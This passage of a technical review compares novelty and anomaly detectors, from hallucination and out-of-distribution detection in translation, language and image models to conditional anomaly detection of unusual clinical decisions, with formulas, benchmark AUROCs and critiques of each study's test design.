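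Comparing against references made detection of fully detached hallucinations considerably worse. One possible reason is that a few good translations also have highly concentrated attention. A search through 1,000 references will often find some of them, and they heavily influence the score because it averages only the four smallest distances. This cannot happen with Wass-to-Unif, which uses no stored examples.

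Wass-Combo recovers the loss by using Wass-to-Unif for cases of extreme concentration. Its AUROC depends on the threshold for switching between the two scores. It was 0.858 with the threshold at the 99th percentile, 0.872 at the 99.9th, and 0.847 at the 99.99th, which is hardly better than Wass-to-Data alone. A weighted average of the two scores never beat Wass-to-Data. Guerreiro and colleagues report these trials on the same translations as their main results, so some of Wass-Combo's lead may come from a favourable threshold.

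Strongly detached hallucinations remained the hardest for the attention-based detectors, probably because the degree of detachment varies. LaBSE detected them much better, but using it requires another large model, while the attention weights are already available when the translation is finished.

Some severe errors occur with normal attention. If the model copies the source sentence, it attends to the words one after another, as it would in a good translation, so Wass-Combo misses the copy. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a simple text comparison can catch exact copies. The idiom example from RAINPROOF was also a copy, but its next-word distributions lay far from every reference, so attention and next-word distributions can reveal different errors. Wass-Combo also missed mild repetitions such as "in design and design".

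They checked the pattern on two other language pairs, with 7,000 translations each. For these, they counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three raters gave it the lowest quality score, 1 out of 100. Almost all of the 237 Romanian–English hallucinations were fully detached, and Wass-to-Unif did better than Wass-to-Data, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.965. Almost all of the 30 Nepali–English hallucinations were oscillatory, and Wass-to-Data did better, with 0.902 against 0.815, though these figures are imprecise because the sample is so small.

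The token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.264 on the Nepali hallucinations. It ranked most of them as more normal than ordinary translations, presumably because a phrase becomes more probable as it repeats.

### From distributions to embeddings

Neither method transfers easily to large language models. Most of these models have no separate encoder, so they lack the cross-attention that Wass-to-Data uses. A detector could use the attention to the prompt instead, but it would have to separate the source sentence from the instructions around it. RAINPROOF needs complete next-word distributions, and an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens omits the tail that made low orders of α useful.

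Broad training also makes it harder to say what counts as novel. Darrin and colleagues tried RAINPROOF on NLLB, a translation model that covers so many languages that an unfamiliar one is hard to find. They gave the model text in a different language from the one declared. Comparison with references by Fisher–Rao distance scored 0.54, close to chance, while the probability of the whole translation scored 0.80. They conclude that the text contradicted the declared language but was not really novel to the model.

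Two detectors from 2026 also compare text with normal examples, but they use embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent text, instead of probability distributions. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses the information lost when a text's token embeddings are averaged. In the paper's example, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every novel text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). All the texts average to roughly (0, 0), so comparing averages cannot separate the novel texts from the normal ones.

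Their detector learns several directions in the embedding space. For each direction, it takes a weighted average of a text's tokens, giving more weight to those further along the direction, and compares the result with the same average over the whole training corpus. Along the direction (1, 1), the normal texts have one token with a high value, which dominates the average. Both tokens of the novel texts have a value near zero, so the two kinds of text are now easy to separate. With equal weights, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. At test time, the detector compares each text with a summary of the corpus and does not search for neighbours.

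Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news, using news from other publishers, online forum posts and chat conversations as novel inputs. The first column of the table shows results using embeddings of the article, and the second using embeddings of the generated summary.

| Score | AUROC, input | AUROC, output |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.804 | 0.885 |
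| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Entropy of the next-word distributions | – | 0.793 |
| Perplexity, from the probability of the summary | – | 0.638 |

On the output side, the nearest-neighbour distance clearly beat both scores based on the model's probabilities alone. The comparison does not include a search for the nearest next-word distributions, so it does not show whether RAINPROOF's approach would have done as well. AP-OOD's advantage was also much smaller in English–French translation. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs, it accepted 70% of novel ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

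Hofmann and colleagues describe a known failure that would be difficult for RAINPROOF to detect. When a summariser trained on BBC articles receives one from CNN, it often outputs "All images are copyrighted". If that sentence also occurs among the outputs for the reference articles, the next-word distributions for the CNN article could closely match stored ones, even though the article is novel. A detector that compared embeddings of the input article would not have this problem.

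*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies neighbour comparisons to language model safety. Its detector flags prompts that are unusual compared with a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three embedding models represent each prompt. For each model, the detector computes four statistics, such as the number of reference prompts that are closer to the test prompt than to their own k-th nearest neighbour. Another model, fitted only to harmless prompts, turns the twelve numbers into a score.

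When set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in two collections of tweets, the detector flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts, while the best competing safety models flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. But the harmless prompts came from collections of instructions and questions written for chatbots. Tweets differ from these in style whether or not they are offensive, so the test may partly measure how well the detector distinguishes tweets from instructions. A fairer test would use harmless tweets as the normal data. Two of the four statistics also depend on which other prompts are in the test batch, so the same prompt can receive different scores in different batches.

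## For image classifiers, does comparing class probabilities beat comparing features?

An image classifier's last hidden layer outputs a list of numbers, called features. A linear layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities. A detector can compare a test image with training images using the features, logits or probabilities. Most successful detectors compare features, often combined with the classifier's confidence, but there is little direct evidence on whether comparing class probabilities instead would work better.

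The class probabilities contain no information that the features lack, because the network computes them from the features. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 features. With ten classes, its final linear layer reduces them to ten logits, so it ignores at least 502 of the directions in which the features can vary. The softmax function discards one more, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a shoe differs from a typical cat only in the ignored directions, both get the same probabilities, and only a comparison of features can detect the shoe. But ordinary cats may also differ from one another in these directions, for example because of the background, and this variation can outweigh a smaller difference that does affect the probabilities. Comparing probabilities could therefore work better or worse than comparing features.

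### Comparing distributions over a logit

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, compare test and training images by their predictive distributions over a logit instead of over the classes. For each class, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from the values at similar training points and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Each Gaussian process predicts its class's logit from 32 features taken from an intermediate layer of the network. The prediction for each image is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Close to the training images, μ is near the network's own logit and σ is small. Far from them, μ returns to zero and σ grows to a fixed maximum.

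The detector measures the KL divergence from the Gaussian of a reference image r to that of the test image t, with the test image first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\|r)=\ln\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\mu_r)^2}{2\sigma_r^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the reference image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar test image with a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1 has a divergence of 0.13. An unfamiliar one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has a divergence of 34.9. (The paper prints the logarithmic term at twice its correct size. In that version, a test image with the reference's mean and twice its variance gets −0.19 instead of 0.15, so it looks more normal than an exact match.)

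The reference images are training images of the class that the network predicts for the test image. Chen and colleagues set these images aside before fitting, because a Gaussian process reproduces the values at its own training points with no uncertainty, which would make every new image look strange by comparison. In their experiment on handwritten digits, they held out about 200 images per digit. The score is the average divergence from all the held-out images of the predicted class, so the method doesn't search for a nearest neighbour. An unusual 7 may therefore get a high score even if a few of the held-out 7s are just like it.

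The method also depends on features more than its use of KL divergence suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that the detector flags any test image whose features are far enough from those of the training images in its predicted class. When the network confidently misclassifies a shoe as a cat, the Gaussian process can still give the image a low mean and a wide spread if its 32 features are unlike those of cats.

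When the normal images were handwritten digits and the threshold accepted about 95% of them, the detector flagged 76% of clothing pictures as novel. The energy score, which is computed from the logits alone and needs no reference images, flagged 61%. Both flagged at least 98% of house numbers and small photographs. The detector did much worse when the normal images came from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It flagged 35% of novel images on average, while the Mahalanobis distance between features flagged 60%. Chen and colleagues explain that the Mahalanobis detector used labelled novel images, so this comparison does not settle which approach is better.

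The Gaussian process's AUROCs are not comparable with those of the other detectors, because each is the average of two rates at a single threshold, the share of normal images accepted and the share of novel images flagged. For clothing, (0.955 + 0.756)/2 gives the reported 0.855. Some of the other detectors' results on the ImageNet photographs also look wrong. The energy score has AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.09, and reversing its sign would raise them to between 0.91 and 0.98.

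### Nearest neighbours among logits

Logits keep information that class probabilities lose. For example, the logits (10, 5, 1) and (4, −1, −5) are 10.4 apart but give the same probabilities, about (0.993, 0.007, 0.0001). *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* uses the distance between logits as a novelty score. In its basic version, the score is the Euclidean distance $d_k(x)$ from the test image's logits to those of the k-th nearest training image.

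A second version also searches each class separately. Let $d_k^c(x)$ be the distance to the k-th nearest training image of class c, and let $c^*$ be the class for which this distance is smallest. With C classes, the score is

$$S(x)=d_k(x)+d_k^{c^*}(x)-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne c^*}d_k^c(x)$$

The added terms are low when the image is much closer to one class than to the others. Suppose there are three classes and $d_k$ is 2. If the distances to the classes are 2, 12 and 12, the score is 2 + 2 − 12 = −8. If the distances are 2, 2 and 12, the score is 2 + 2 − 7 = −3. The second image counts as more novel, even though it is just as close to the training data, because it could belong to either of two classes. The class terms bring back the main weakness of entropy, which treats ambiguous images as novel.

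The table gives the average AUROC of both versions and of two scores that need no reference images, for networks trained on 5,000 images. For handwritten digits, the novel images were clothing and three kinds of written or printed characters. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images, which resemble the normal ones, came from CIFAR-100. The far-OOD images, which differ more clearly, were house numbers, scenes and textures.

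| Score | Digits | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.794 | 0.827 | 0.930 |
| Largest logit | 0.761 | 0.828 | 0.933 |
| Nearest neighbour among logits | 0.922 | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Nearest neighbour, with class terms | 0.940 | 0.832 | 0.927 |

The neighbour search helped greatly on digits, where entropy was unreliable. With only 500 training images, entropy had an AUROC of 0.145 at detecting handwritten characters from other alphabets, so most of them looked more normal than the digits. The nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.991 on the same images.

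On CIFAR-10, the basic version performed much worse than entropy, and adding the class terms only raised it to about entropy's level. Those terms measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which is close to what entropy measures. The method's performance on these photographs may therefore owe more to the added confidence measure than to the comparison with neighbours.

The paper also averages each image's logits over 500 networks sampled from a distribution over plausible weights. With these more reliable logits, searching for neighbours brought no overall advantage. On digits, the largest average logit and the neighbour score with class terms both had an AUROC of 0.964. On CIFAR-10, the largest average logit did better, at 0.926 against 0.909.

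These results do not show whether searching logits works better than searching features, because the paper does not test a feature-space search. It also does not test a divergence between class probabilities, so the effect of the softmax is unknown.

### Entropy over training images

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) give each test image a probability distribution over the training images instead of over the classes. Each probability describes how strongly the test image is linked to a training image. A normal image should have strong links to a few similar images, while a novel one should have weak links to many, so the score is the entropy of the distribution.

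The detector computes the links for a whole batch of M test images at once. It treats the N training images as sources that each hold a weight of 1/N and the test images as destinations that must each receive 1/M. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the weight, where the cost $C_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the features of training image i and test image j. An additional term, controlled by λ, rewards plans that spread the weight out. The solution has the form

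$$P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}\,v_j$$

with the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ set so that every image sends or receives the right total. The detector then divides the weights arriving at each test image by their sum and computes the entropy:

$$q_j(i)=\frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_l P_{lj}},\qquad S(x_j)=-\sum_i q_j(i)\ln q_j(i)$$

The factors $u_i$ are essential because, if they were all equal, the score would depend only on differences between the distances. A test image at a distance of 0.1 from each of three training images would then have the same entropy, ln 3, as one at 0.9 from each. The limit on how much weight each training image can send changes this, because normal test images take most of the weight held by the training images around them, while a novel test image receives small amounts from many training images.

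Unlike measuring a divergence to a neighbour, this method never compares the test image's distribution with that of a training image. The score also depends on the rest of the batch, so the same image can get different scores in different batches. The method cannot work with a single test image, because all of each training image's weight then goes to that image, and the entropy is ln N whether the image is novel or not.

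Feng and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.806 on the near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as novel, compared with 0.769 for nearest-neighbour distance in the same feature space. With a network trained contrastively, to give images of the same class similar features and other images different ones, the AUROCs were 0.842 and 0.701. Without optimal transport, the entropy score's AUROC on the contrastive features fell to 0.544, barely better than chance.

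The advantage over nearest-neighbour distance was often larger on far-OOD tests. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.864 for scenes, against 0.769 for nearest-neighbour distance, and 0.995 for house numbers, against 0.842. But according to the paper, the competitors' figures in this comparison come from another study, so differences in the networks may account for some of the gap.

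A detector that uses the whole test set has an advantage over one that scores each image on its own. It can detect that hundreds of house numbers in a batch form a group, which is impossible from a single image. When Feng and colleagues tried smaller batches, their method beat a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance once a batch had more than 32 images, and its performance rose with batch size before levelling off. The method is therefore a reasonable option for checking a collection of images, but not for a system that must decide on each image as it arrives.

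### Distances between features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* uses the simplest feature comparison, which ignores the classifier's output. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the Euclidean distance from the test image to the k-th nearest training image. Normal images tend to have longer feature vectors than novel ones, so without scaling, a normal image can be farther from the training images than a novel one is. On ImageNet, scaling reduced the false positive rate (FPR) from about 99% to 38%. Here and below, FPR is the share of novel images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones.

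The logit-based detector does not scale its vectors, and this may be one reason why it did poorly on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18, nearest-neighbour distance did better than scores computed from the classifier's output. Its average FPR over five far-OOD datasets was 29%, compared with 38% for the energy score and 58% for the highest class probability. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.946, 0.931 and 0.909.

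The results on ImageNet are less favourable. The table gives the FPR for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

| Novel images | Energy score | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs (iNaturalist) | 56% | 60% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 59% | 69% |
| Scenes (Places) | 65% | 78% |
| Textures | 54% | 11% |
| Average | 58% | 55% |

Nearest-neighbour distance has the better average only because it detects textures so well. It did worse than the energy score on the other three datasets, and its average AUROC was also lower, at 0.844 against 0.862. A texture image is a repeated pattern with no object, so its features are probably unlike those of any ImageNet photograph. The texture may still resemble some class enough for the classifier to produce a large logit.

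Contrastive training reduced the average FPR of nearest-neighbour distance from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 38% on ImageNet. These improvements are larger than most differences between scores on the same network, so comparing detectors is of little use unless they use the same features. But in the near-OOD test of Feng and colleagues, contrastive training made nearest-neighbour distance worse, reducing its AUROC from 0.769 to 0.701.

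Contrastive training adds a small network after the features and trains on its output. Distances between the original features worked better than distances between these outputs on every test dataset. The paper suggests that the original features preserve more information because they have many more dimensions. The same reasoning would favour features over class probabilities, but the evidence is indirect because the added network has a different purpose from a classifier's output layer.

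### Combining confidence with similarity

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that confidence and feature distance fail on different images. A classifier trained on cats and dogs is likely to have low confidence on a fox but may have high confidence on an image unlike any animal. Feature distance easily detects the non-animal image but may miss the fox, because the fox lies between the two classes and is close to both.

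Their detector multiplies the test image's confidence s(x) by an average over k training images:

$$S(x)=s(x)\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}s(x_i)\,\cos(h_i,h)$$

Here h and $h_i$ are the features of the test image and of training image i, and the cosine measures their similarity. A high score means that the image is normal. By default, the confidence is the negative energy, $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for logits $z_j$, which is high for familiar images. The set $N_k(x)$ contains the k training images with the largest product of confidence and similarity. For example, a training image with confidence 12 and similarity 0.7 (product 8.4) ranks ahead of one with confidence 5 and similarity 0.9 (product 4.5). Including the confidence favours typical members of a class over odd training images.

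The formula multiplies the classifier's confidence for the test image by its confidence for the neighbours, but does not compare them. A test image with a confidence of 12 and a neighbour with 6 give the same product as a test image with 6 and a neighbour with 12, if their similarity is the same. The formula also ignores which classes the classifier favours. A test image classified as a dog can get a high score even if it resembles training images that are confidently classified as cats.

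Park and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on ImageNet with one ResNet-50. The table shows averages over five novel datasets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.902 | 43% |
| Average similarity to k neighbours | 0.907 | 44% |
| Energy score | 0.908 | 40% |
| Product of the energy score and neighbour similarity | 0.922 | 34% |
| Neighbour term alone, including the neighbours' confidence | 0.916 | 30% |
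| Full method without the neighbours' confidence | 0.918 | 36% |
| Full method | 0.929 | 28% |

The neighbours' confidence is useful even when the detector ignores the test image's own confidence. Adding the neighbours' confidence to the average similarity reduced the FPR from 44% to 30% with the same features. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that storing the classifier's output for training images can improve a search among features. It supports using the output to select reliable neighbours, but does not show whether differences between class probabilities reveal novelty.

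The full method also beat both of its components on three other networks trained on ImageNet. When Park and colleagues replaced the normal test photographs with a newer set from the same classes, the ResNet-50's AUROC fell only from 0.929 to 0.917. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the full method reached 0.864, the energy score 0.855 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.842. Park and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the weaker classifier and features of a network trained on few, low-resolution images. The paper also includes a baseline called "KL", but it measures the divergence of the class probabilities from a uniform distribution and uses no training images.

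### Results from 2026

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) provides a more recent comparison and a detector that replaces the neighbour search with one stored direction per class. The method builds on the Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different items in a collection. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and N if all N are completely dissimilar. The detector measures how much a class's diversity would increase if the test image were added to it. For example, a normal cat image would add little diversity to a collection of cat images, and a shoe image would add more.

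An exact calculation would require a large matrix for each class, so Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the direction $u_c$ in which the features of the class are strongest, together with its eigenvalue $\lambda_c$. This eigenvalue is the average of $(u_c\cdot h)^2$ over the training images of the class, with all features scaled to length 1. For a large class of $N_c$ images, their formula for the increase $\Delta_c$ in the logarithm of the diversity simplifies to approximately

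$$N_c\,\Delta_c(x)\approx2\left(1-\frac{(u_c\cdot h)^2}{\lambda_c}\right)$$

If $\lambda_c$ is 0.8, a test image with a squared alignment of 0.8 scores 0, the same as an average member of the class, and one with 0.2 scores 1.5. The detector sums these scores over the most probable classes, weighting each by $p_c^\gamma$, the predicted probability of the class raised to an adjustable power. In some settings it also subtracts a similar score for the whole training set. The detector therefore uses class probabilities to choose and weight the classes, but does not compare them with the probabilities of training images.

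The results below are AUROCs averaged over the same three ResNet-18 networks for each dataset. When CIFAR-10 is the normal dataset, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. When CIFAR-100 is normal, they come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Generalised entropy is a score like entropy with an adjustable exponent that changes how much small probabilities count.

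| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Generalised entropy | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.814 | 0.827 |

Nearest-neighbour distance beat both scores based on class probabilities on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it beat them only for far-OOD images. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, it did worse than generalised entropy on both near-OOD images (0.670 against 0.774) and far-OOD images (0.872 against 0.907). The Vendi Novelty Score did best on both, at 0.807 and 0.937.

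The advantage of features over class probabilities therefore shrank and then reversed as the number of classes rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A longer list of class probabilities may preserve more information about the image, which could explain this trend. But the datasets also differ in image size and the networks in architecture, so the number of classes may not be the cause. The tests are also not fully comparable, because Pasarkar and Dieng count nature photographs from iNaturalist as far-OOD for ImageNet, while Park and colleagues cite a classification that counts them as near-OOD.

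The Vendi Novelty Score's lead can narrow when competing detectors also use class probabilities. Pasarkar and Dieng added the same kind of probability weighting to a detector that compares a sample's Mahalanobis distance to each class with its distance to the whole training set. On ImageNet, the detector's average AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.883, close to the Vendi Novelty Score's 0.885. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the weighting made almost no difference. Class probabilities thus improved a feature-based detector where there were many classes, but they were used to weight the distances and were not themselves compared.

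A strength of this comparison is that the real novel images did not influence the detectors' settings. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned the detectors that needed tuning on normal images mixed with random noise images. But noise is much easier to recognise than a photograph of an unfamiliar object, so settings that suit noise may be poor for near-OOD images. This could have disadvantaged nearest-neighbour distance on ImageNet, where its near-OOD result was especially weak.

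### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies switches from comparing features to comparing class probabilities while keeping everything else the same. The Gaussian-process detector computes its distributions from features, and the logit-based study does not include a feature search. Nearest Neighbor Guidance and the Vendi Novelty Score use the classifier's output to weight feature similarities, while the transport method defines a distribution over training images.

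A direct test would use one trained classifier, one reference set and the same number of neighbours throughout. It would vary how the detector finds the neighbours and what it then measures, which gives four scores:

- the distance between features, with neighbours chosen by features (the method of *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, averaged over k neighbours)
- the divergence between class probabilities, with neighbours chosen by features ($S_{\text{input}}$)
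- the divergence between class probabilities, with neighbours chosen by class probabilities ($S_{\text{dist}}$)
- the distance between features, with neighbours chosen by class probabilities

The two scores that choose neighbours by features use the same neighbours, so the difference between them would show the effect of comparing probabilities. Entropy and generalised entropy should serve as controls. If $S_{\text{dist}}$ does no better than these, the reference images add nothing to the class probabilities. A further version with logits would show how much the softmax function worsens detection. Since the best detectors combine several signals, the experiment should also test whether adding a divergence improves a detector that already uses feature distance and the classifier's confidence on the test image.

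The test should include near-OOD images, far-OOD images and many ambiguous normal images, like those in Dirty-MNIST, because the benefit of reference images would hardly show without the ambiguous ones. Researchers should choose k and the other settings without using the novel test images, and repeat the experiment on several independently trained networks.

With ten classes, $S_{\text{dist}}$ would probably rank images much as entropy does, since images the classifier is confident about nearly always have a close match in the reference set, and uncertain ones have one less often. With 1,000 classes, the two scores could differ more. A classifier may often split its probability between two breeds of dog but hardly ever between a dog and a shoe. If the probabilities are the same in both cases, so is the entropy, but $S_{\text{dist}}$ is high for the dog and shoe because no training image has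 a similar distribution. ImageNet would therefore be a better test than CIFAR-10 of whether comparing class probabilities helps.

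## How is an observed outcome tested against the outcomes of similar cases?

Many datasets record an outcome for each case, such as a doctor's decision or the number of bicycles rented in an hour. Conditional anomaly detection is used to find outcomes that are unusual given their context, meaning everything else known about the case. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011) gives the example of a drug whose usual dose rises with age. A dose that is common among older patients would be unusual for a young one, even if neither the dose nor the patient is unusual on its own.

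The detector chooses the neighbours by input, here the context c, and uses their outcomes to estimate the conditional distribution p̂(·|c). The test case has only a single outcome a, which one can treat as a distribution that gives a a probability of 1. Its KL divergence from the neighbours' distribution, with the test case first, is

$$-\ln \hat p(a|c)$$

Flagging improbable outcomes is therefore the same as flagging large divergences.

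### Comparing a patient with the 40 most similar ones

Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for hospitals in 2007. Alert systems traditionally depend on rules that experts write by hand, which takes a lot of time. The 2007 method learns from past records instead, on the hypothesis that a decision that is unusual for similar patients may be a mistake. It has four steps:

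1. Find the past patients whose context is most like the current patient's.
2. Fit a probability model of the decision to these patients.
3. Compute the probability of the decision that the doctor made.
4. Raise an alert if this probability is below a threshold.

Suppose 38 of the 40 most similar patients went to hospital, and the doctor sends the current patient home. The simplest estimate of the probability of this decision is 2/40, or 0.05. This estimate is noisy. If doctors send home 10% of patients like this one, about 22% of random samples of 40 such patients will include two or fewer who were sent home.

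Valko, Cooper and colleagues (2008, posted online in 2026), in *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*, tested two more elaborate estimates on patients with pneumonia. The first, naive Bayes, combines how common each of the patient's attributes is among those who went to hospital and among those who went home, as if the attributes were independent given the decision. The second, the softmax model, gives closer patients more weight:

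$$\hat p(a|c)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}e^{-d(c_i,c)^2}}{\sum_i e^{-d(c_i,c)^2}}$$

The records covered 2,287 patients from 1991 to 1994 and described them by attributes that an earlier study had linked to mortality. Three physicians independently judged 100 of the decisions about whether to treat a patient at home or in hospital. A decision counted as anomalous if at least two physicians disagreed with it or all three were unsure. Of the 100 decisions, 23 were anomalous.

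The results depend on the distance d. Euclidean distance gives irrelevant attributes as much weight as relevant ones and counts duplicated attributes twice. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) learns a distance that makes each patient's nearest neighbours predict that patient's decision as well as possible. Relevant component analysis (RCA) also uses the decisions, but only to estimate how the attributes vary among patients with the same decision.

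A hospital can't use a detector with many false alarms, so Valko and colleagues considered only thresholds that flag at most 5% of acceptable decisions. The table gives the average share of anomalous decisions caught over this range, which would be 2.5% for random guessing.

| Distance | Softmax, all patients | Softmax, 40 nearest | Naive Bayes, 40 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 18.0% | 20.2% | 16.8% |
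| Mahalanobis | 12.2% | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| RCA | 11.6% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| Euclidean | 8.0% | 8.0% | 16.4% |

Learning the distance helped the softmax model considerably because the distance determines every patient's weight. It made little difference to naive Bayes, which uses the distance only to select the 40 patients. The selection itself mattered more for naive Bayes, which detected only 11.6% when fitted to all patients.

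These differences are based on very few cases. One decision is 4.3% of the 23 anomalous ones, so the advantage of NCA over the Mahalanobis distance with 40 neighbours is about one decision. With 77 acceptable decisions, the 5% limit allows at most three false alarms. The sample is also unrepresentative. Valko and colleagues included 21 of the 100 cases because a naive Bayes detector had flagged them, so anomalies that naive Bayes overlooks are probably underrepresented.

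The physicians judged whether they agreed with a decision rather than whether it was rare, so the study tests the hypothesis behind the method as well as its probability estimates. Physicians' judgments and the method's results are bound to differ sometimes, because an unusual decision can be right for reasons missing from the record, and a mistake that most doctors make will look normal.

### Isolated cases and cases at the edge

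A harmless case can cause a false alarm if it is far from all past cases. There is then no good evidence about which outcome is normal for it, but the softmax formula can still give one outcome a probability close to 1. Suppose the closest past patient, at a distance of 5, went to hospital, and the next closest, at a distance of 6, went home. Their similarities to the new patient are about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁶, so neither is a useful comparison. But dividing each similarity by their sum gives hospital treatment a probability above 0.9999, and the detector will raise an alert if the doctor sends the new patient home.

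A fringe case lies at the edge of the region where its outcome usually occurs. A detector that measures only how typical the context is for that outcome rates the case as anomalous, which is misleading if no other outcome is more common there.

Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2011, posted online in 2026), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, try to avoid both kinds of false alarm with a graph that connects similar cases. Let $y_i$ be the recorded outcome of case i, either +1 or −1, and let $w_{ij}$ be the similarity of cases i and j, which shrinks exponentially with their squared distance. The method gives each case a soft label $\ell_i$ by minimising

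$$c\sum_i(\ell_i-y_i)^2+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(\ell_i-\ell_j)^2+\gamma\sum_i\ell_i^2$$

The first term keeps the soft labels close to the recorded outcomes, the second makes similar cases have similar soft labels, and the third pulls all of them towards zero. At the minimum,

$$\ell_i=\frac{c\,y_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,\ell_j}{c+\gamma+\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Each soft label is a weighted average of the case's own outcome, its neighbours' soft labels and 0. The 0 acts as the label of an extra node, called a sink, that is linked to every case with strength γ. The anomaly score $|\ell_i-y_i|$ is the gap between a case's soft label $\ell_i$ and its recorded outcome $y_i$.

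The table shows how this works for a case with outcome −1 when c and γ are both 1. With these settings, soft labels deep inside a region of identical outcomes are +0.5 or −0.5, and the calculations assume that the surrounding cases keep these values.

| Case with outcome −1 | Soft label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a region of −1 cases | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Isolated, with a total similarity of 0.01 to +1 cases | −0.50 | 0.50 |
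| Alone among +1 cases, with a total similarity of 10 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| One of five close −1 cases, each with a total similarity of 3 to surrounding +1 cases | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The isolated case scores the same as an ordinary one. A fringe case whose neighbours share its outcome also gets a low score, because having fewer neighbours does not by itself make its outcome conflict with theirs.

The last row shows an advantage over ordinary nearest-neighbour methods. A detector that uses only the four closest cases compares each member of the group of five with the other four, which have the same outcome, and so classifies it as normal. In the graph, the surrounding cases shift all five soft labels towards +1, which reveals the whole group as anomalous.

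An isolated case scores low largely because its own recorded outcome is given weight, although Valko and colleagues credit the sink. Without the sink, the isolated case in the table would still score only 0.02. The sink is essential if the recorded outcome has no weight. Without it, the soft label would then be +1 however weak the links to +1 cases, while a sink with γ = 1 would reduce it to about 0.01.

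### Do soft labels find more anomalies?

Valko and colleagues compared the method with four others on three synthetic datasets and three real ones. The real data were wine ratings, house prices and the fuel economy of cars, each split into high and low values to create two outcomes. They switched 3% of the outcomes at random in each of the six datasets. The table shows how often each method ranked two cases in the same order as the true anomaly score did; guessing would score 0.5. For the synthetic data, the true score is the probability of the opposite outcome.

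| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | Wine | Houses | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft harmonic functions | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.630 | 0.745 | 0.713 | 0.726 |
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 0.666 | 0.646 | 0.605 | 0.676 | 0.444 | 0.614 |
| Classifier (support vector machine) | 0.598 | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.750 | 0.585 | 0.371 |
| One Gaussian per outcome | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.545 | 0.751 | 0.567 | 0.659 |
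| One boundary per outcome | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.594 | 0.442 | 0.272 | 0.501 |

Soft harmonic functions were best on five datasets and nearly best on the sixth. But with 3% of outcomes switched, about 94% of pairs of cases contain no switched outcome. In the real datasets, an unswitched case's true score depends only on how close its original value is to the cut-off between high and low. Results on these datasets therefore mainly show how well a method ranks borderline cases, not how well it finds errors.

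A more relevant study, conducted with clinicians, used the records of 4,486 patients after heart surgery, divided into 51,492 daily snapshots with 9,282 features each. The outcomes were 749 possible laboratory orders and medications. With so many features, all patients would have been almost equally far apart, so Valko and colleagues weighted each feature by how well it predicted the order in question.

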